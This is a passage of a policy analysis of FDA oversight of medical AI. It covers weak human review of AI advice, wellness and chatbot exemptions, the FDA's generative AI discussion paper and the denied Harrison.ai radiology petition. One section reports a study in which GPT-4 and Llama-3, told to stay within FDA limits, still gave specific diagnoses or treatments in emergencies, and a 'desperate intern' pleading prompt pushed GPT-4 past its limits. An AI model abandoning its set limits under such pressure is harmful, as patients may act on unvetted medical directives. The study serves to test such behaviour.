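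The researchers told participants which model they had and warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. They also showed them how much each characteristic counted. Participants were still as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They tended to favour women without AI but favoured men with the generic model, which also turned their choices against Italian applicants.

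Even when the software clearly graded one applicant above the other, the participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People can reject many of a model's recommendations and still be influenced by its bias, so a high override rate is poor evidence that oversight works.

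In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The European Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. *BiasLab* (2026) cites another hiring study that found much stronger deference. People in that study chose the candidates favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose evenly across groups.

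### Time pressure and the cost of disagreeing

Experiments usually give reviewers more time than their jobs do. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Los Angeles court that grants default judgments, which creditors win because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each case against over a dozen legal requirements, in files of about 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 debt cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor after ordinary human review, without AI assistance. In 4% the creditor should not have won, in 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct first.

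Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, with AI advice on 560 assessments. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of these, about 7%. The rate was the same with and without time pressure, but under pressure their estimates were further from the truth. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the advice was sound, so the experts must have accepted a higher share of the wrong advice.

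A doctor who notices an AI's error may still have a reason to follow its advice. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research that found doctors who depart from an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

### Where people and software did better together

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in a US agency where teams of about five workers decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal from home. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the agency did not investigate more families overall.

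The workers did not just investigate the families with the highest scores. The researchers could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, but their estimates suggest that workers who had the score did better than the algorithm would have done by itself. The algorithm used past child welfare records, while the workers also knew the details of the new allegation and could discuss whether the family's situation had changed. The score seems to have saved them from having to piece together the family's history.

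Worledge and colleagues also found a benefit in an experiment with 66 law students, who reviewed debt cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant recommended whether each case met each legal requirement and cited the relevant passages in the file. Students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, though the students had more time and resources than court staff do.

Citations probably worked better for the law students than for the dermatologists because their questions were easier to settle. Anyone can check whether a sworn declaration gives the date of the last payment, but deciding whether a medical article supports a diagnosis takes expertise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

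Trials of AI-assisted diagnosis have had mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians using GPT-4 with physicians using conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a trial by Everett and colleagues that year found that physicians improved whether they consulted AI before or after forming their own opinion, but did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

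Evidence from routine care is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had chatbot support from notes by doctors who did not. This suggests the doctors were not copying the chatbot's output. The comparison does not show how they would respond to a wrong recommendation.

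### How detection rates and error rates combine

Let e be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong. Let d be the detection rate, meaning the share of those wrong outputs for which the reviewer still reaches the right decision. Reviewers can also reach the wrong decision when the software was right, and h is the share of right outputs for which this happens. The final error rate is then:

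e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × h

The table leaves h out and counts only the software's errors that reach patients or applicants in 1,000 cases. The software's two error rates and the 80% detection rate are illustrative. The 80% rate comes from *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulated reviews in the main US food assistance programme and assumed that staff would correct 80% of real errors after AI had flagged them. Unflagged errors are harder to spot. The other detection rates come from experiments.

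| Detection rate | Basis | Errors per 1,000 cases if the software is wrong 10% of the time | If it is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Assumption in the food assistance simulation | 20 | 4 |
| 45.5% | Very experienced mammogram readers | 55 | 11 |
| 34% | Physicians in the dermatology study | 66 | 13 |
| 19.8% | Inexperienced mammogram readers | 80 | 16 |

The 34% comes from Chanda and colleagues' published counts. Their assistant was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those. The 64.6% reported earlier is much higher because it covers only physicians who were right at the start. In 44 of the 92 decisions, the physician's first answer was also wrong, so there was no correct answer to go back to. Human review is a weak check when the reviewer has difficulty with the same cases the software gets wrong.

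We can calculate all three terms of the formula from the same counts. The assistant was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, and physicians were wrong in about 10% of the decisions where it was right. Per 1,000 decisions, physicians let through 83 of the assistant's errors and added 91 of their own, for a total of 174. Physicians alone would have made 292 errors, and the assistant alone 125. Physicians did clearly better with the assistant than without it, but their review did not make its answers safer overall.

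Pre-market review can measure the software's error rate, e, by testing it. A regulator that relies on human review instead may know neither e nor d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Both rates determine how many errors get through, and a better value of one can make up for a worse value of the other. Software that is wrong 3% of the time, with reviewers who catch 34% of its errors, lets through errors in about 2% of cases. So does software that is wrong 10% of the time with reviewers who catch 80%.

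People may catch errors at different rates in practice than in these experiments. Participants saw wrong advice far more often than users of a good product would, and people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. But clinicians may take more care with real patients than with written cases. The trials also used language models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that are much weaker than current ones. Newer models should make fewer errors, but nothing in this research suggests that people will be better at catching those that remain.

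### Which kinds of review count as a safeguard

Human review deserves some weight when the reviewer has information the software lacks and time to use it, as the child protection teams did. It also helps when the reviewer can settle the question by checking a document, as in the debt cases. Group discussion may make review more effective, though the child protection trial did not isolate its effect.

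The evidence does not support an exemption that depends on one professional who sees the same data as the software and has only an explanation or a citation to judge its output by. The hiring and lending experiment showed that telling people a model is biased is not enough either.

Regulators could ask makers to prove that human review works for their product. A maker could give intended users a set of outputs with known errors and report how many errors they catch, much as in these experiments. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers called for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. They had found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Criterion 4 does not require such tests.

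## Wellness products and general-purpose chatbots: exemption by stated purpose

The decision support exclusion covers only software for health care professionals, so companies that sell body measurements or health advice directly to the public cannot use it. They usually say instead that their product has no medical purpose. If the FDA accepts this, it either does not consider the product a device or chooses not to enforce the device requirements, and nobody reviews the product before sale.

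### How a maker's claims decide device status

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, which a company that sells to the public can largely set through its claims. A wristband that estimates heart rate with a light sensor is a fitness product if the company sells it to runners for pacing, but a medical device if the company says it detects an irregular heartbeat. The company can change the wristband's status by rewriting its app and advertising, without changing the sensor.

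The FDA does not have to accept a company's stated purpose for its product. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) lists features that turn a wellness product into a regulated device, whether they appear in the labelling, advertising or user interface. They include references to specific diseases, clinical thresholds, treatment advice and claims that the product is as good as a clinical one.

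A company's knowledge of how people use its product carries less weight. Under an FDA regulation, a company does not intend an unapproved use of an authorised device merely because it knows that health care providers use it that way. This protection does not cover use by consumers or products the FDA has never authorised, so lawyers can still argue about how much knowledge matters in those cases.

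### The wellness exclusion and the 2026 guidance

The Cures Act exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software, such as a step counter, covers only functions unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. It does not extend to hardware such as the sensor in a watch or ring. Makers of wearables therefore also depend on the FDA's general wellness guidance, in which the agency says it does not intend to regulate low-risk products sold solely for general wellness.

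The agency has long allowed two types of wellness claim. A company may say its product helps with something like sleep or fitness, without mentioning any disease. It may also mention a chronic disease if experts generally accept that a healthy lifestyle lowers the risk of that disease or helps people live with it.

The FDA reissued the guidance on 6 January 2026, the same day as its new guidance on decision support. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, it kept its definition of a general wellness product but greatly expanded the range of products that fit. Wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability can now qualify. They have to meet six conditions:

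- The product is non-invasive and not implanted.
- It uses no technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.
- Its maker does not intend it for diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease.
- Its maker does not intend it to replace a device the FDA has authorised.
- Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action.
- It shows no values that mimic clinical ones, unless the maker has validated them.

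The maker's own testing or published studies can be enough to meet the last condition, and the maker does not have to send either to the FDA. ArentFox Schiff points out that the agency did not say how much validation is sufficient.

Under the 2026 guidance, a sensor that measures glucose through tiny needles remains a medical device because it pierces the skin. A watch that estimates glucose with light may be a wellness product, although a wrong number from either could do as much harm. In February 2024, the FDA warned people not to rely on watches or rings that claim to measure glucose without piercing the skin, because someone with diabetes might take the wrong dose of insulin. The guidance deals with that danger mainly by restricting what the maker may say, so a company cannot sell such a watch for managing diabetes, though people with diabetes can still buy it.

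Gonzalez and Newberger also found the rules on displayed values hard to reconcile. In one place the FDA allows validated clinical values, and in another it bars diagnostic thresholds. When a reading falls outside a range "appropriate for general wellness use", a wellness product may tell users that a professional's opinion could help, but it is unclear how a company would set that range. The notification also cannot call the reading abnormal or name a disease. A user could therefore be advised to see a doctor without being told why, which is less useful than either a proper warning or no notification.

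### The WHOOP letter and the reversal

Six months earlier, in July 2025, the FDA had taken nearly the opposite position in a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands. The letter concerned a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure, which WHOOP presented as a wellness tool. The FDA said that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", so the feature was a medical device even if WHOOP tied it to wellness. The agency added that the feature was not low-risk, because a wrong reading could have serious consequences.

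| Issue | WHOOP letter, July 2025 | General wellness guidance, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a blood pressure estimate be a wellness output? | No, because the measurement itself is medical | Yes, under the six conditions |
| How much does the maker's stated purpose count? | It cannot outweigh what the product measures | It largely decides, if the labelling, interface and outputs match it |
| What about wrong readings? | They are a reason to treat the feature as a device | The maker validates values that look clinical and avoids medical claims |

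Between the letter and the new guidance, the FDA changed its interpretation of a law that Congress had not amended. Gonzalez and Newberger, who thought the agency had invented the idea of an "inherently associated" measurement, wrote that the guidance "guts" the letter.

The FDA's reasoning in the letter was too broad. Heart rate and body weight are also closely associated with disease, so taken literally, the argument would make a bathroom scale a medical device whatever its maker claimed. The FDA had also applied it unevenly. It had long left heart rate monitors in Apple, Garmin and Google watches unregulated, but told smaller companies that asked about similar products that theirs were medical devices.

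But the FDA had a point about blood pressure. Many people know that 150 over 95 is high without an app saying "hypertension." People may also see 118 over 76 and stop taking their blood pressure tablets. Limiting the maker's claims does little to prevent either reaction, so the accuracy of the reading matters a great deal, and the FDA no longer checks it in advance for products that meet its conditions.

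### Chatbots that disclaim diagnosis

General-purpose chatbots benefit from the same logic. Their makers sell them for writing, coding, study and almost anything else, and commonly state in their terms that the chatbots are not for diagnosis or treatment. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. In a paper on digital mental health, the FDA contrasted general-purpose generative AI with "AI therapists" and acknowledged that the foundation models behind such products may not themselves be devices.

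Some companies have moved much closer to medicine while keeping the disclaimer. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps to ChatGPT. OpenAI knew that people were bringing medical questions to ChatGPT, since it reported that more than 230 million a week were asking about health and wellness. But it said that the new product was meant to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

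A company can also add an unregulated function to a regulated product. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI that analyses users' data and recommends changes to their habits. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the outlet that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

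The approach looks strangest in mental health. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the FDA defines digital mental health devices by whether the maker intends them for a psychiatric condition, and consumers may be unable to tell such devices from wellness apps. At a meeting of the FDA's digital health advisers in November 2025, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. Agnew also said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) describes panel members as sometimes lost for words at the agency's questions.

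An opinion piece in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argued that mental health chatbots should not be treated as medical devices because costly rules would keep simple tools from people who need help. Its examples included Ash and Wysa, two apps designed for sensitive conversations. Under a stated-purpose rule, those apps are more likely to face review than a general chatbot that holds the same conversations with far more people. The rule can therefore penalise a company for being open about what its product does.

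### What chatbots do when people ask

A disclaimer might be a fair basis for an exemption if the product's behavior matched it. Gary Weissman and colleagues tested something close to this in a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine. They gave the language models GPT-4 and Llama-3 instructions based on the FDA's criteria for exempt decision support, then asked them for help with preventive care and medical emergencies.

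Both models stayed within the criteria on preventive care. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's amounted to device-like decision support, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment. A longer prompt with examples did not lower these rates. When the prompt was written as a "desperate intern" pleading for direct answers, GPT-4 also gave device-like support in most of the preventive cases.

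The researchers judged the answers against the FDA's 2022 guidance. The agency has since relaxed its position on single recommendations, but it still treats urgent advice as a device function, so the emergency results would probably stand. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But the researchers put the limits in the prompt, where the model could act on them, whereas a sentence in the terms of service does not constrain the model.

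Weissman and colleagues measured the type of advice, not whether it helps patients. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford came closer to measuring that in a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would. When the researchers questioned the models directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from several suggestions.

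Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health itself, also in Nature Medicine in 2026. They wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's background, and collected 960 answers. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. The study used written cases, including deliberately difficult ones, rather than real patients, so the figure does not measure how often the product fails in daily use, but it does show the kind of error that a reviewer would have looked for before launch.

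### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. In a disclaimer in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says it is not proposing a policy or describing the evidence it expects from companies, and that it does not address whether it has the legal authority for the ideas it discusses.

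The FDA's main idea for judging risk is a two-axis grid. The first axis is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels: giving non-directive information, directing action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics reports examples from the agency that show how the axes combine. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department and advising on a change in insulin dose both rank high, although the software only supplies information in each case. Prescribing antibiotics autonomously for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

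Several details seem aimed at how chatbots work. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. An answer becomes more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the further concerns that patients may be less able than professionals to judge an output, and that a conversation may become more directive as it goes on. The FDA would also count errors of too much caution as well as too little, since sending everyone to hospital does harm.

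The FDA is considering an approach to testing such products modelled on how the medical profession assesses doctors, who are not tested on every possible patient. The company would first run the finished product, including its settings and safeguards, through benchmarks, since testing every conversation is impossible. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, staying within scope under adversarial prompting, and performing equally well for people with different dialects or levels of literacy. The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. It could do this in several ways, from running the product on past patients' records to conducting a prospective clinical study, which the FDA would not always require.

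Bean and colleagues' results support the second stage, because benchmarks on the model alone would have missed most of the problem. The FDA also has to choose a standard of comparison, and Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two candidates, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". Half of clinicians perform better than the median, so a patient with a good doctor could get worse care by switching to a product that only just passes the second standard, though a patient with no doctor might benefit from it.

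The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly supports this and argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study can predict. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Monitoring would suit software that changes often, but it finds some errors only after they have reached patients.

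The FDA may have little experience reviewing generative AI. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. However, Innolitics says the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model, in December 2025. The two may differ over what counts as a generative AI device, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol.

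None of this applies to a product that isn't a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls device status a threshold issue that the FDA's paper does not clarify. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reads the FDA as signalling that substance and context will matter more than labels, even for products that companies market as purely informational. That would be a real change if the FDA applied it when deciding what counts as a device. So far the FDA has applied it to how risky a device is, and a company whose disclaimer keeps its product from counting as a device avoids that assessment.

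### More than 500 comments

Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a company needs, but opposes using them to assign devices to a legal class or route to market. It asks the FDA to settle first whether each function is a device, including under the Cures Act exclusions, and to publish objective criteria with worked examples. Without these, it argues, two companies could describe similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design around the boundaries rather than the risk.

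The Chamber disagrees with the FDA's suggestion that patient-facing tools may be riskier. It compares a tool that collects information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication, and says risk should be judged by how a tool's output leads to action. This is a fair objection to presuming that all patient-facing tools are riskier. But when people use a tool at home with no appointment planned, only the patient evaluates the output before acting on it. The Chamber would also replace "competency" with tests of specific tasks, so that passing does not suggest general medical ability.

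Physicians' groups were more concerned with who should be responsible for generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

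Device makers disagree about what they want from the FDA. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that, in an earlier round of comments, the industry group AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted its review pathways updated. After the 2026 paper, UpDoc's chief executive told MedTech Dive that FDA leadership was needed to avoid a patchwork of rules, while Aidoc's chief executive called specific guidance helpful but not critical.

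Some patient advocates want regulation to reach beyond a product's stated purpose. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that there should be more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA could go even as far as it has suggested. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports questions about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

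The FDA had not turned the paper into draft guidance by early November, when *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on the comments. The agency has listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among its projects for the current fiscal year. Covington expects formal policy on generative AI to take months or years, because the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's first discussion paper in 2019.

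### Stated purpose or foreseeable use

The best argument for relying on stated purpose is that it limits what the law covers. People foreseeably use search engines, encyclopaedias and kitchen scales for medical reasons, and a rule based on foreseeable use alone could make all of these medical devices. Companies also control their own claims, so they can know in advance whether their products will count as devices. The FDA tried a broader approach in the 1990s, when it claimed authority over cigarettes partly because smokers foreseeably used them for the effects of nicotine. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2000 without deciding whether foreseeable use can show intent.

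Supporters of a foreseeable-use rule can answer that a chatbot, unlike an encyclopaedia, asks about the user's symptoms, gives an answer for that one person, and may tell them to stay at home. Unlike a maker of kitchen scales, the company can also see in its own data that people use the product this way, and it can change how the model responds.

A stated purpose deserves the most weight when it also limits what the product does. A wristband that shows only a recovery score cannot give its wearer a false blood pressure reading. The stated purpose deserves less weight for a wristband that shows blood pressure, and the least for a chatbot that will discuss chest pain with anyone who asks. FDA rules already treat a product's design as evidence of intent, so the agency could treat a chatbot's health features and typical answers the same way without adopting foreseeability as a general test. The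 agency's scale of directiveness could help separate a chatbot that explains what a blood test measures from one that tells a user to change a dose.

A company could respond to a stricter rule by making its chatbot refuse medical questions, which would most hurt people who cannot easily see a doctor. Some of them would have received better advice from the chatbot than from anyone else available to them. Review could instead concentrate on a few dangerous failures, such as missed emergencies, which a company can test for before release without validating every answer the chatbot might give.

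## Radiology AI and the attempt to skip device clearance

Makers of software that analyses scans cannot use the exemptions described so far. Criterion 1 keeps their products out of the decision support exclusion, and a program that looks for tumours could not plausibly be sold as a wellness product. They accept that their products are devices, mostly in Class II, and that each new one normally needs 510(k) clearance. The FDA can still spare them a fresh review, either by exempting a whole type of device from the 510(k) requirement or by agreeing in advance to a plan for changing one particular device.

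### Exempting a type of device

Section 510(m)(2) of the device law lets the FDA exempt a type of Class II device if it decides that a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. The agency can act on its own initiative or in response to a petition. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets out the timetable for petitions. The FDA publishes the petition, takes comments for 60 days, and must issue a final decision within 120 days of publication. If it does not respond within 180 days of receiving the petition, the law treats the petition as granted, so a type of device could become exempt without the FDA ever deciding that the exemption was safe.

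The FDA generally considers four factors:

- The device has no significant history of false claims or of risks that come from its basic characteristics.
- The characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established.
- Users would readily notice a change that affects safety before it caused harm, or the change would not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
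- Changes are unlikely to move the device into a different class.

An exempt device stays in Class II. Its maker must still meet the special controls for that type of device, which can include performance testing, but the FDA no longer reviews the results before sale.

### Agreeing to changes in advance

AI devices may need frequent updates because hospitals buy new scanners and the mix of patients shifts. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness ordinarily requires a new 510(k). In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can release those changes without a new submission.

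For example, a company might plan to retrain its software on images from more brands of scanner, and to release the new version only if it misses no more cancers than the old one. The FDA would review the method and the pass mark, but would not review the test results before release. The plan generally has to keep the device within its original intended use, so a company could not use it to turn a tool for collapsed lungs into one for breast cancer.

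The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in August 2025, according to the technology company IntuitionLabs. Much depends on how well makers test their updates. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* identifies software changes as a substantial cause of recalls.

### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 the consulting firm Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology AI company that held eight FDA clearances at the time. Harrison.ai wanted the FDA to let any company with one relevant clearance launch further products without a 510(k). The proposal covered four types of device.

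| Device type | What the software does | Earlier clearance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (medical image analyzers) | Marks areas of an image that may be abnormal | Any one from the first three rows |
| Diagnosis of lesions suspicious of cancer | Assesses a finding the radiologist has already identified | Any one from the first three rows |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Finds and assesses abnormalities | Any one from the first three rows |
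| Triage and notification | Alerts staff to scans that may be urgent | Triage and notification only |

The three interchangeable types were so broad that a company with a cleared detection tool for chest X-rays could have launched one for mammograms without submitting it to the FDA. Harrison.ai estimated in *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* that the affected categories made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

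In return, companies would have had to monitor the product's performance after sale, let users export its results, and put the instructions inside the software. They could have sold the product only to sites that trained their staff on it and whose users could interpret the images without it. The existing special controls, quality rules and duty to report adverse events would still have applied, and companies could still have submitted a 510(k) if they preferred.

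The company based its case on what it called an innovation gap. As Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, it argues that manufacturers offer Americans cut-down versions of their products because they seek clearance for only a few narrow tasks. Harrison.ai says doctors elsewhere can use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. It also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033. These figures come from a company that sells radiology AI, but its basic complaint is reasonable, because a radiologist looks for everything on an X-ray and a tool cleared for one finding helps with only part of that job.

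### Comments for and against

The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed to the exemption. "Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices," in *Radiology Business*, reports that two other radiology AI companies, Lunit and Quibim, supported it. Lunit argued that repeating the 510(k) process for every small update or new type of lesion adds little safety when the manufacturer is experienced. Quibim wanted the exemption to require transparency and user training.

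The industry was divided over the petition. RevealDx, which had received a clearance that month, asked the FDA to reject it entirely because monitoring after sale was not yet well established. RevealDx also had a commercial reason to want competitors to go through the same process. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, said the existing framework filters out algorithms that perform poorly.

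The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption but accepted that the petition identified real problems. It pointed out that radiology AI, unlike a broken scanner, can fail without anyone noticing, because a missed tumour looks like a normal result. It also rejected the idea that one model's success predicts another's, since a mammography model and a lung nodule model learn from different images and patients. Instead of an exemption, it wanted the FDA to require change control plans and to let radiologists as well as vendors report problems directly to the agency.

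The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed the petition nor flatly opposed it, but listed ten changes the FDA should make if it granted the exemption. The college was concerned that a company could seek clearance for an easy product to qualify for the exemption, then launch a much harder one under it. It therefore suggested that the earlier clearance should match the new product's device type, technology and kind of imaging. Experience with flat chest X-rays should not count towards software for three-dimensional CT scans, and clearance of a narrow, single-task model should not generally count towards a general-purpose one.

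The college also noted that companies would choose their own product codes, which determine the rules that apply to a device. It wanted the FDA to check those choices when a company listed an exempt product. Radiologists also worried that nobody pays them to validate software. Large hospitals might manage the extra work, but most practices would have to trust the manufacturer.

### The denial

The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before it would have succeeded by default. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency cited the public interest and also argued that it could not legally grant the exemption.

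Carey describes the FDA's main reasons for rejecting the exemption arguments in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency wrote that a clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes behind the cleared device, let alone those a future device would need. It also refused to treat detection and diagnosis tools as interchangeable, because testing whether software finds a lesion takes different methods from testing whether it correctly scores a lesion a radiologist has already marked.

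The FDA supported this with its own records. Over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) it eventually cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the companies already had an authorisation for a similar product.

Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily detect any change that made the software worse. The FDA disagreed because the right answer is often unavailable when the radiologist reads the scan. If software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, the doctor may be unable to tell whether it is right without a biopsy. This view of human review is stricter than the one behind the decision support exclusion, but the difference makes sense because a doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline, while the image alone may not show whether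 a faint shadow is cancer.

The last main objection was that manufacturers would have judged their own product's risk and chosen a post-sale monitoring plan to match, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans individually. The agency suggested that companies use change control plans and early discussions with its staff instead.

Harrison.ai replied in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that change control plans do not solve its main problem, the evidence the FDA demands for software that looks for many findings. It particularly objects to studies that compare how well several radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. The company prefers tests of the software alone, because clinicians routinely verify AI output. The American College of Radiology had made a similar suggestion for products restricted to qualified readers.

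The experiments on human review make that reasoning hard to accept, because the software's accuracy alone does not show how doctors will perform with it. Testing only the software would be cheaper and could cover many more findings, but it would miss the mistakes people make because of the software.

The company has continued to seek FDA authorisation in the ordinary way. In November 2026 it announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation (2026)* that the agency had granted the designation to its software for drafting radiology reports.

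### What a clearance establishes

The dispute matters more as the number of devices grows. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries in the 4 September 2026 update of the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, and about three quarters of the listed devices are in radiology. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because it relies on AI-related terms in public summaries.

The FDA can clear a device without testing on patients. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the public documents for all 903 AI-enabled devices the FDA had listed by August 2024, 97% of which had come through the 510(k) pathway. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and said they had done none for 24%. The documents were unclear for the remaining 20%.

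Many of the reported studies were weak or poorly described. The documents did not give the design of more than half. Among the rest, 193 looked back at existing data, while only 41 were prospective but not randomised and 12 were randomised trials. Fewer than a third of the studies reported results separately for men and women.

Evidence that the devices improve patients' health is much rarer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials linked to each device authorised by early December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial of any kind.

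These counts are probably too low, because the researchers found the trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries. Trials of patient outcomes are also a higher standard than the 510(k) process sets, and not every tool needs one. If software measures the volume of an organ faster than a technician and just as accurately, a hospital may have good reason to buy it without a trial showing that patients live longer. The lack of outcome trials is more serious for software that changes who gets a biopsy.

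### Recalls of cleared devices

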